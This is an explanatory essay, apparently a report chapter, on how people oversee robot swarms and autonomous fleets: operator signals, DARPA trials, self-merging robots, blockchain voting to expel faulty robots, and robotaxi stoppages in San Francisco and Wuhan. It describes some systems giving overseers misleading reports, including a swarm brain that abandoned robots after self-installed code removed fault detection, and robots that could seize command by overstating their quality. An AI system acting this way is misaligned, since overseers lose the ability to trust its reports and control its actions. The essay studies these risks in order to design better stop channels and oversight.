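In eight of ten simulated environments, most robots chose the best site without help. In the worst environment, only 3.3% did, while 68% chose a poorer one. The best site was further away, behind traps and obstacles. An operator with an aerial photograph could have directed the scouts toward it. But if the robots always obeyed her, she could send them all into the traps if the photograph was outdated.

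In the design of Crandall and colleagues, the operator places virtual attractors and repellents on the map, and the robots treat them as one more piece of information. Each robot has some chance of ignoring a signal. The signals expire, and the operator has to wait before she can place another. If she falls asleep, the robots return to their own search. (Expiring permission works the other way round, since there the robots stop when the operator falls silent.)

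Crandall and colleagues expect that the more influence an operator has, the less the system will tolerate her mistakes. They drew possible curves for this trade-off but did not measure it, and they had not yet tested the interface with users. The method would also need a separate channel for stop orders, which no robot should be free to ignore.

### From students to swarm commanders

The participants in these laboratory experiments were mostly students. Those in the study by Li and colleagues were 23 on average, and all had substantial video game experience. Experiments with such participants can show which of two interfaces is easier to learn, but not how well an operator performs after a year in the job, whether she would notice a rare fault in the sixth hour of a dull shift, or how she would decide if a mistake could injure someone.

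In simulated swarms, batteries, cameras and satellite positioning fail only if a programmer has made them fail. The task is also fixed in advance, which favours programs over human operators. Kolling and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that writing a program for a known task in a simulator is much easier than preparing one for a real mission, where even the goal may change.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested operators with real vehicles in its OFFSET programme. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the programme aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* quotes the programme's manager, who wanted a single operator instead of 100 to 250 soldiers with joysticks.

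The final trial took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's two "swarm commanders", who mostly took turns. The commander sat in a building out of sight of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town like a model on a table. To order a survey of a building, the commander could point at it. A central dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Much of each mission followed a plan the team had written beforehand, which the commander started phase by phase.

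The system combined behaviour switching with a central program that assigned the work, so it was in some respects closer to a fleet than to a swarm. Radio contact required a line of sight to the base station, and vehicles regularly lost it.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, it counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2% reached that level, which comes to about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper's summary says that the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently". Both statements could be true if the overload came in many short bursts.)

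The result is encouraging, but several details weaken it. An eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual workload. A commander in virtual reality relies largely on sight, and an average hides the moments when there is too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a realistic range. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

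The figure of 100 robots also includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of measurement, the commander had 81 to 93 physical ones. The largest shift had 140 physical vehicles, but both commanders directed it together and the researchers recorded no workload data. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and looked after the dispatcher. So the trial shows that one expert can give the orders for a group of this size while a larger crew keeps it running.

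The mix of vehicles may have helped too. On one of the main days, 71 of the 81 physical vehicles were aircraft. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier studies of ground robots, workload rose with the number of robots and performance often fell. Aircraft often meet fewer obstacles, such as kerbs, than ground vehicles do.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a similar test that a second team set itself, with one operator for more than 150 vehicles. DARPA's own goal was to launch 250. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown (2023) studied congestion, which limits the number of vehicles regardless of the operator's mental capacity. The launch area was small, satellite positioning was imprecise, and vehicles blocked one another from doing their tasks.

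### Studies since 2025

In a real mission, the number of vehicles changes as some fail, leave or lose contact. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

When the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, participants tended to report a higher workload than was normal for the new size, as if they were still tired from the previous clip. When it grew by two, they reported a normal or lower workload. These effects were modest. When the number changed by eight or more, they disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. If this carries over to real operators, it could be a bad idea to ask them a difficult question just as a large lost group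 returns. But the participants only watched the swarm, and Hunt and colleagues say that software could often report a missing drone by itself.

In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide a swarm of robots to a target past hazards that were scattered, moving or spreading. They kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94% of tasks, and lost the fewest robots to the scattered hazards. They brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of tasks, though this is a weak measure of success.

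Other recent work replaces menus with ordinary language. In *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025), language models interpret typed or spoken commands and adapt them to what the robots are doing at the time. A preliminary evaluation found that the models recognised users' intentions well and that users were satisfied. These findings do not show that users control a swarm better with ordinary language than with a good menu.

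*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about order and time, such as "inspect the container before moving it". The operator can also correct the robots' information. In one example, the system mislabeled a bottle of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and a human expert changed the label. Such a correction can be more useful than a new order, because every later plan involving the object depends on its label.

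*Auto-HSI* (2026) goes further and lets the user define her own gestures and what they do. She makes a hand gesture, marks its beginning and end with a closed fist, and describes in her own words what the robots should do when they see it. A language model then writes the program that runs on each robot. The system doesn't need a fixed library of behaviours, but the user can no longer assume that somebody has already tested the behaviour. If the program doesn't match what she meant, every robot receives the same error at once. Running the program in simulation first could catch some of these errors.

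Ordinary language doesn't fix a broken link either. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) lists poor communications among the conditions that still need more research, along with remote control of several swarms at once and when people can trust swarms.

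## Experiments with robots that split, merge and expel members

When part of a swarm loses contact with its operator, the robots in that part have to organise themselves. Much of the evidence on how they can do this comes from one laboratory, IRIDIA at the Université libre de Bruxelles, which has worked for about two decades on robots that join into one system, separate and rejoin.

### One brain for several bodies

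In *Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (2017), Mathews, Christensen and colleagues used marXbots, round robots 17 centimetres wide. A marXbot attaches to another by inserting a three-fingered gripper into a ring around the other's body. Attached robots exchange messages over Wi-Fi and act as one robot, with a single *brain unit* making the decisions for all of them.

The attached robots form a tree with the brain unit at the root. Every other unit has one parent and may have children. Each unit stores a description of itself and of everything below it, including the hardware, the angles at which the units are attached, and any broken sensors or motors. The brain unit therefore has a description of the whole body, while a unit with no children has only a description of itself.

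When two of these composite robots merge, the brain unit of the one that attaches hands control to the brain unit of the other. A single message then carries a description of the new units up the tree, and each unit on the way adds its own part of the layout. Splitting takes even less work, because the top unit of the departing part already has a description of everything below it and can become that part's brain immediately.

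The brain unit sends a general command, such as to back away from an object, and each unit works out how to move its own wheels. In a demonstration with ten robots, the researchers moved a green target around them. The robots lit the lamps closest to the target and backed away if it came too near. They responded the same way whether they were separate, joined into two larger robots or joined into one.

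Larger bodies react more slowly. A message takes 0.1 seconds to pass from one unit to the next, so if the furthest unit is *l* steps from the brain, a reaction can take 2 × *l* × 0.1 seconds, half for the report to reach the brain and half for the command to return. For the body of ten, this was one second. A line of 100 units with the brain at one end would need 20 seconds, and a stop order given to the brain would take 10 seconds to reach the other end. Mathews and colleagues estimate that in compact bodies *l* grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, which is too optimistic for large bodies on a flat floor. Their formula gives about 10 steps for 1,000 units, but 1,000 round robots packed around a central one form 18 rings, which puts the furthest robots 18 steps away.

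To detect failures, the brain unit regularly sends out a signal called a *heartbeat*, which each unit acknowledges and passes on to its children. A unit that stops receiving heartbeats treats its parent as faulty, and a parent that receives no acknowledgement treats the child as faulty. Units further down wait longer before reacting, which gives the faulty unit's children time to take over.

The researchers tested this with eight robots in a Y shape. When they made the brain unit fail, its three children detached and became the brains of three separate robots, which then merged into a shape as close as possible to the old one. When they made another unit fail, the body shed the part containing it and added two spare robots. The robots followed rules that the researchers had written for this shape, so the demonstrations show that the repair is possible but not how often it would work.

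In these robots, a unit that no longer hears from its brain takes control, whereas under expiring permission it would stop. An operator who switched off the brain to stop the body would therefore create several new brains. The designers could prevent this by adding an instruction to stop to each heartbeat, which already carries instructions for what to do after a fault.

The heartbeat reveals only units that have stopped responding. Each unit has to detect its own partial failures. A brain that sent bad commands would still pass the heartbeat test if it kept sending heartbeats.

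### Merging without touching

Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, replaced the grippers with radio links. They used ground robots called e-pucks and small drones with downward-facing cameras. Two robots could exchange messages only if one was in the other's field of view. The e-pucks relied on the drones' cameras, so an e-puck outside every drone's field of view had no visual information.

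Every robot starts as the brain of a one-member system and carries a plan of its target formation. When two systems meet, each tries to recruit the other, and the robots compare a number called *quality*. The robot whose system has the lower number becomes a child of the other robot and brings along all the robots below it. The number is random by default, but designers can base it on something useful, such as the size of the group. A robot refuses recruitment by a system it recently left, which keeps a group that has just split from merging again at once.

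Each child sends its parent information about what is nearby, and the parent sends back movement instructions. A child can deviate from these instructions to avoid an obstacle. It can also send an alarm in all directions that makes the whole group react, so an emergency signal doesn't have to start at the brain.

In one mission, the robots had to go through the wider of two openings in a wall, and they used the quality number to choose it. A robot that had information about both edges of an opening left its parent and set its quality according to the opening's width. The others then regrouped around the robot that had first found the wider opening, and that robot became the new brain.

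In the rescue mission, a group was missing one or two robots, which were waiting somewhere along a passage between rows of obstacles. The brain ordered one robot to leave with a small team and run a rescue program. That robot became the new team's brain and lowered its quality so that its old group could recruit it again later. The team followed the obstacles until it had found and recruited enough robots, then returned by the same route. When it met the home group, the home group's quality was higher, so the two merged. All five trials, each with eight robots, succeeded. So did all five trials of a second version, in which the robots first had to push an obstruction out of the way.

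The preprint of the same work, *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), gives the details of each test. The simulated rescue was much simpler than the real one because the robots only split and merged, without searching for anything.

| Test | Real robots | Simulated robots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a field of obstacles | 8, in 10 trials | 50, in 100 trials | All completed |
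| Passing between narrowing walls | 8, in 5 trials | 65, in 50 trials | All completed |
| Rescue | 8, in 10 trials | 50, in 50 trials, splitting and merging only | All completed |
| Random permanent failures | 8, in 5 trials | 65, in 100 trials | Most groups continued |
| Radio outage of 30 seconds | Not tested | 65, in 50 trials | At most 3 robots left behind |

Zhu and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the robots and their assigned places in the formation. In simulation, it stayed below half a metre once a group had formed. Errors with real robots were larger than in matching simulations, usually by less than 25 centimetres, but an e-puck is only about 7 centimetres wide. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the robots would join the right group than that they would keep a tight formation.

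The robots also became less reliable at forming one group as their number grew. In simulations with up to 125 robots, they always formed one within the time allowed. About 5% of runs with 125 to 220 robots failed, as did about 20% of runs with 220 to 250.

The tests of permanent failure showed that a decentralised group can still depend on particular robots. When an e-puck failed, the others stayed together, but when a drone failed, some of the e-pucks below it lost contact. Another robot could take over as the group's brain, but the two drones carried its only cameras. When both drones failed in one of the five real trials, the remaining e-pucks abandoned the mission.

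In simulation, the researchers gave each of 65 robots a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of failing. The surviving robots regrouped in every run, but in some runs the failed robots trapped them before they could finish. The robots also regrouped by themselves after the 30-second radio outage. They lost a few members and did not have permission to search for them, though a search might have brought some back.

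### Why these mergers are easy

The robots in these experiments have very little to negotiate because they all run the same control program, interpret the quality number in the same way and adopt the winner's plan. A merger settles which robots belong to the group and which one commands it, and the losing brain's goals disappear. If the two brains had different goals, the procedure would not compare the reasons for them.

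This works well for a planned separation. The rescue team left on the brain's orders, and its new brain lowered its own number as the team left. After an accidental separation, a merger could override an order that reached only one group, as can happen when robots merge their records. If a group's quality is its size, four robots that the operator has ordered out of an unsafe building would go back to searching as soon as a group of six recruited them. Designers could instead give the highest quality to the group with the most recent order from the operator, but they would have to think of this rule before the robots set out.

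A robot could also take over a group by reporting a quality it doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues tested robots that stopped working, and outages of cameras and radio, but not a robot that misled its group. Their robots also ran programs that people had written. If each group had learned new behaviour during a long separation, the robots would have to merge their learned policies as well, which often fails.

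### Later systems

In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) let the brain change every robot's program during the mission. The robots started with no instructions for avoiding obstacles. When the group got stuck, its brain described the situation to DeepSeek R1, an outside language model, and asked for better code. The brain installed whatever code came back and sent it to its neighbours, which installed it and passed it on.

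This succeeded in one demonstration with six real robots and in 17 of 20 simulated runs with 34 robots. In the other three runs, the new code removed the brain's mechanisms for detecting when other robots were stuck. The brain went on with most of the group and left the rest behind. An operator who relied on the brain's reports would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Nobody reviewed the new code before it spread, so one bad answer from the language model could have caused a common-mode failure that disabled every robot. The researchers suggest a stricter separation between code that updates may change and protected code. The functions that detect stuck robots and those that carry out a stop order would be obvious choices to protect.

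*LLM-Guided Decentralized Exploration with Self-Organizing Robot Teams* (2026) uses a different rule for merging, based on team size. Each robot has a desired team size, which is five while it explores and one while it goes to recharge. Two teams merge if both are recruiting, they are close enough, and the combined team would not exceed its members' desired size. A team of three can therefore merge with a team of two, but not with another team of three. A robot that needs to recharge leaves by itself. The rule keeps teams small enough to be useful, but it doesn't require merging teams to have the same orders.

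*Facultative Swarming* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues start with independent robots and build a hierarchy from them. It asks instead how a system that starts with central control could fall back on self-organisation when conditions require it. That question is closer to the situation of a fleet, which has a central service and could lose it.

### One bad robot among many

A robot that stops responding is fairly easy to replace, but one that fails only partly can do more damage. In the early 2010s, the roboticists Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield studied a swarm that moves together towards a beacon, and found that a robot whose motors have failed but which still signals to its neighbours can hold back the whole swarm. The others treat it as a working member and stay near it, whereas they would leave it behind if its radio had failed too.

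Bjerknes and Winfield also found that larger swarms can be less reliable than smaller ones, although people often assume that extra robots make a swarm safer. If each robot has a 2% chance of losing its motors during a mission, and one such robot is enough to hold the others back, the chance that a swarm avoids being held back is 82% with ten robots and 13% with a hundred. Real swarms may be able to pull away from a single stuck robot, which would improve these figures, but a larger swarm is also more likely to contain several.

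Extra robots help when the group averages its members' work instead of waiting for all of them. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 robots that had trouble estimating how much of a large floor was white. As the researchers added honest robots until there were 30, the error fell towards zero. The error also fell when a third of the original robots were faulty, because the newcomers diluted the false reports.

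Intermittent faults are also difficult to handle, because a robot can pass a check and fail a minute later. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) uses networks in which nearly every robot has two parents, at different distances from the leader. One can also be its parent in a self-organizing nervous system. The robot might compare that parent's messages with the other's, or switch to the other if that parent becomes unreliable.

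### Voting members out

Dilution stops working if bad robots arrive faster than good ones. Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote to expel members. Their method is meant for *open swarms*, which robots from many owners can join during a mission, so nobody has checked all the members beforehand.

The robots record their votes in a *blockchain*, a list of entries grouped into blocks, and every robot has a copy. Each block contains a short code calculated from the previous block, so changing an old block would invalidate all the later ones. The blockchain also contains a *smart contract*, a program that counts the votes and announces which robots have to leave. The "DAO" in the paper's title stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group that makes decisions through votes and contracts of this kind.

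Only the robots present at the start can add blocks, and after adding one, each must wait for a certain number of further blocks before it adds another. The chain can therefore keep growing only if more than half of these founding robots take part, much like a quorum. This limits the danger of split brain, because after a partition at most one side can go on expelling members for long. If both sides have added blocks by the time they meet, the robots keep the chain with the higher score, which depends on how many blocks it has and whether robots added them on their turn.

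In the main experiments, small wheeled robots drove around a floor of 3.55 square metres with white tiles in two of its corners. The robots had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Each robot sent in estimates, and the contract averaged them. Some Byzantine robots always reported 0%. Other, evasive ones lowered the average with reports plausible enough to escape an older detection method, which used a fixed public threshold.

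About every eight minutes, each robot examined the others' recent reports for suspicious ones. An expulsion then took three steps:

- **Proposal.** At least half of the robots, and no fewer than five, had to propose an expulsion.
- **Voting.** Each robot with voting rights submitted a list of suspects, and the contract collected these lists until the robots had added five more blocks.
- **Removal.** The contract expelled every robot that was on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it.

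If only eight robots submit lists, four votes would be half, but the contract would still require five. This minimum prevents four colluding robots from expelling another robot on their own, however few robots take part.

New robots had to complete probation before they could vote. The researchers compared a short probation, which required one valid report, with a long one, which required ten. They ran three experiments in simulation, each lasting an hour, with ten runs for every combination of probation and type of Byzantine robot.

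| | Existing faults | Attempted takeover | Growing swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots at the start | 12, of which 4 Byzantine | 12 honest | 12 honest |
| New robots per expulsion | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Other arrivals | None | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes |
| Chance that a new robot is Byzantine | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Result with long probation | Fewer honest robots expelled | Byzantine share peaked at up to 80%, then fell below 33% | Swarm nearly doubled, and almost no evasive robots remained |
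| Result with short probation | More honest robots expelled | Byzantine share reached up to 100% and stayed high | More evasive robots remained |

Zakir and colleagues measured the shares of Byzantine robots (true removals) and honest robots (false removals) that the swarm expelled. Long probation produced fewer false removals in all three experiments, and its rate of true removals was as high or higher. In the first experiment, the estimate stayed within five percentage points of the truth against evasive robots, regardless of probation length. Theory does not guarantee this accuracy with four Byzantine robots among twelve, which is one more than the Byzantine bound allows.

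The takeover experiment shows most clearly why probation matters. When probation was short, Byzantine newcomers gained voting rights almost immediately and helped to expel the founding robots. Because only founding robots can add blocks, the blockchain could then stall, preventing any further expulsions. These runs therefore had few expulsions, which an overseer might have mistaken for a sign of a healthy swarm.

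Even with long probation, many honest robots were expelled, especially in the growing swarm. One reason was that the white tiles were clustered, so a robot that had stayed in a white corner honestly reported a high figure and looked faulty to the rest. The robots that had found a spill the others hadn't seen faced the same problem, except that here the majority could expel the minority for knowing more about one part of the floor.

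The other reason lies in how the robots looked for conspirators. They flagged groups of three or more whose reports were nearly identical. That works against robots that all report 0%, but honest reports also become more alike as the swarm approaches the right answer. The better the honest robots did their job, the more they could look like a conspiracy. (Requiring suspicion over several rounds, which the paper mentions as an option, might spare robots that had one odd result, but probably not honest robots that keep agreeing.)

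Probation can show only that a robot has behaved well so far. Zakir and colleagues say this kind of voting can take a robot's full history into account, which would help against a robot that behaves well until the others trust it. But the version they tested used only recent reports.

The tests on real robots covered only the attempted takeover. They started with eight robots on one square metre and never had more than 24 active. The robots checked one another every two and a half minutes instead of every eight, because their batteries would not have lasted with the longer interval. Each of the four combinations of probation and Byzantine robot had one run on real robots and ten in matching simulations. The number of robots fell in a broadly similar way in both. This shows that the procedure can run on physical machines with real radios, but four runs are too few to establish how often it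 expels the wrong robot. The comparison also covers only the number of members, not the accuracy of their estimates.

### Where the overseer stands

Zakir and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding a central authority. An open swarm with many owners may have no single body that all of them accept. An authority that vets every newcomer would also defeat the purpose of letting robots join freely. A person who has to approve each decision in real time can become a bottleneck, or a single point of failure if she drops out.

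The first reason is convincing for machines with rival owners, but it hardly applies to a warehouse or a robotaxi company, where one firm owns everything and is responsible for it. The last is a reason not to ask a person about every decision, but it doesn't rule out giving her the power to stop the swarm, since she wouldn't have to use it often.

The tested system also has some central authority. Its designers chose the voting rules, and the robots could not change them. Whoever assembled the founding robots also decided which machines could vote from the beginning and which could ever add blocks. An owner who arrived later would have to trust that choice.

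People did not vote in these experiments, but Zakir and colleagues propose a role for them. Committees of people would set the rules, such as how many votes an expulsion takes, when the swarm must pause and which actions need a person's signature. The robots would make routine decisions within these rules. If the robots could propose changes to the rules, a compulsory delay before each change took effect would give a supervisor time to reject it. People could also intervene directly, but only in ways the rules already allowed. Zakir and colleagues recognise that self-executing rules can't correct their own mistakes, and that attackers have robbed human organisations run by such rules through flaws in their contracts.

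They also suggest letting the robots vote on which one becomes the brain of a self-organizing nervous system. Candidates would need a record of good work, and the others could vote to remove a brain that performed badly. This would make it harder for a robot to take command by overstating its quality, but a vote would take much longer than comparing two numbers.

The blockchain's main advantage for an overseer is that she can see afterwards which robot voted against which, though it doesn't record why. Zakir and colleagues want each robot to keep its detection method secret so that Byzantine robots can't learn how to avoid it, but this secrecy could also keep an overseer from finding out whether an expelled robot was faulty, unlucky or unpopular. Owners could deposit their methods with an auditor, who could check a disputed expulsion without making the methods public.

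The incentives in the voting rules also need scrutiny. Robots deposit tokens when they submit an estimate, and after an expulsion the contract divides the expelled robot's tokens among those that voted against it. This encourages robots with the same owner to look for faults, but if the robots have rival owners, a majority could profit from expelling a competitor's honest machines.

A vote is also too slow for an emergency. The target time between blocks was 15 seconds, and poor connections often lengthen it, so the five-block voting period alone takes at least 75 seconds. A stop order therefore has to work without a vote, and expelled robots have to obey it too. Expulsion makes the other robots ignore a machine's reports but doesn't switch off its motors, so someone still has to retrieve a robot that doesn't leave.

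## Incidents in civilian fleets

Companies that run fleets sometimes have to retrieve machines that don't move away on their own. In San Francisco, people had to fetch stopped robotaxis at least 63 times during a blackout on 20 December 2025. About a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan three months later, and a light show in Sydney lost 89 drones in May 2026. Officials, companies and journalists have offered explanations that vary widely in quality. The fullest official account of such a failure covers a 2023 drone show in Melbourne.

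### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The blackout began with a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E, and about 30% of the city lost power, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and says they worked in smaller outages.

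City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one for every four or five signals crossed, though some of those cars may have been stuck behind other traffic. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably also a count of stoppages, because one car can stall several times and Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas, according to the Cyprus Mail.

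The people who answer the cars' questions work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. These figures date from two months after the blackout and don't show how many of the 70 could help San Francisco or how many of the 3,000 cars are normally on the road. Waymo gave the same two numbers in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), but declined there to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles on the grounds that it was confidential.

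Seventy people are normally enough because they don't watch the cars. A car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, and any suitably trained person can answer, on average within seconds. The car may reject the advice, and it usually resolves the question before anybody replies. A blackout overwhelms the staff because it creates the same ambiguous situation for a large part of the fleet at once, so requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

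Many cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on while they waited, although Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its remote staff can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. They probably stayed there because they hadn't lost contact. In its letter, Waymo mentions pulling over when the connection is unstable or lost, and it distinguishes the time a message takes to travel, a fraction of a second, from the time until somebody takes up the request. A car with a good connection may therefore have had no instruction to pull over while its request went unanswered. Designers could close this gap by making cars respond to an overdue answer as they would to a lost connection.

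Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had considered three other explanations. The power cut might have brought down the wireless network, the cars might have rejected everything the staff suggested, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account fits the last of these best. The order in which staff answered requests mattered because the stopped cars blocked one another. If staff answer requests in order of arrival and the car at the front of a jam sent its request last, no car in the jam can move until they reach that request. Smith suspects that this problem is hard to fix in a system that treats every car as independent.

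Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves to avoid adding them all to traffic at once. It resumed service a day later. Waymo links the pause to the city's appeal to residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of the company's chief executives and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). Some cars didn't return by themselves, which led to the 63 manual retrievals. Firefighters, police or other first responders moved at least two of them.

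A Waymo representative told California's utilities commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing on 2 March, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The blackout overloaded the channel the cars use to request help, and the surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response.

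Waymo has since changed the driving software so that cars have more information about regional outages and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge how well the changes work until the next large blackout.

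Critics wanted more than a software change. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Both favoured requiring additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that giving the vehicles more autonomy could have resolved the jams, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The risk of an earthquake is a reason to prefer his remedy to more staff, because a quake might knock out the mobile network along with the traffic lights, and remote staff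 then couldn't reach the cars.

### Cars that ran out of charge

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. After a fireworks display, they sat in a traffic jam until their batteries apparently ran out, and some stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo's employees and the fire department needed several hours to reach and remove them, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). This account draws on news reports and social media posts, so the empty batteries are a press explanation, not an official finding.

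If these cars did run out of charge, better remote assistance would not have freed them, because they could not have followed any advice. Waiting is a safe fallback only while a vehicle has energy, as with drones that hover during a network partition. An organised fireworks display is much easier to plan for than a substation fire. A company could keep cars with a low charge away from the area that evening, or send them out early.

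### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports of robotaxis stopped in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

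In an account quoted by 金融科技日报's Chinese news article *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger's car turned a corner, stopped and displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Ten minutes later the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Another passenger said that the system cut off his emergency calls and that he needed more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some passengers stayed inside because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

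The overseers could therefore talk to some of the passengers, but there is no report that they could move the cars from a distance.

Nobody has published an official finding on the cause, although a city transport official promised one on 2 April. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). 金融科技日报 found that Baidu still hadn't explained the cause or its remedy by early September.

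*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 凤凰网科技, gives the most specific explanation of the stoppage. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered their minimal-risk manoeuvre and made them stop where they were. This would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, and it agrees with what the agent told the passenger. But the commentary names no source, and a faulty software update could look much the same from the street. If the explanation is correct, the cars responded to the lost link as their designers intended, much like units whose permission to act expires, and that design left people in the middle lane.

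Accounts of collisions conflict. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that there were no accidents or injuries. The Chinese commentary mentions several rear-end collisions by drivers who couldn't avoid the robotaxis in time. A Korean article by 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, also reports rear-end collisions. Minor collisions would be compatible with the police statement, which ruled out injuries, so they may well have happened, but the only evidence for them is press reports.

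Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. In April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, though The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this. Under the freeze, companies couldn't add robotaxis, start pilot projects or move into new cities. Baidu's rivals kept running their existing services, but a failure in one company's fleet had stopped the whole industry from expanding. Regulators finished a safety review in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

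Apollo Go's cars reappeared on Wuhan's streets in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could order rides in three districts. The service was still patchy in early September. Users in one outlying district completed trips, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came for a long time.

### Where a car should stop

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is supposed to end in a *minimal-risk condition*, but people disagree about whether a car stopped in a traffic lane qualifies. Smith has campaigned for years to add a minimum requirement to the definition used by SAE, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3 of SAE's automation scale, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, where the car has to manage by itself.

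A car can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes. If its cameras or main computer have failed, driving on in search of a parking space might be more dangerous than stopping. But a car that has lost only its radio link still has the sensors and software it was driving with, and could use them to leave the ring road. The sensible manoeuvre therefore depends on which part has failed, and a rule that stops the car for every fault will be wrong for some of them.

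Whether pulling over works also depends on how many cars do it. One car can usually find a place to stop. A hundred cars parked in a row need about 650 metres of free kerb, and if they all go to the same street, the later ones will block it. A test with one car on a closed track would not reveal this problem.

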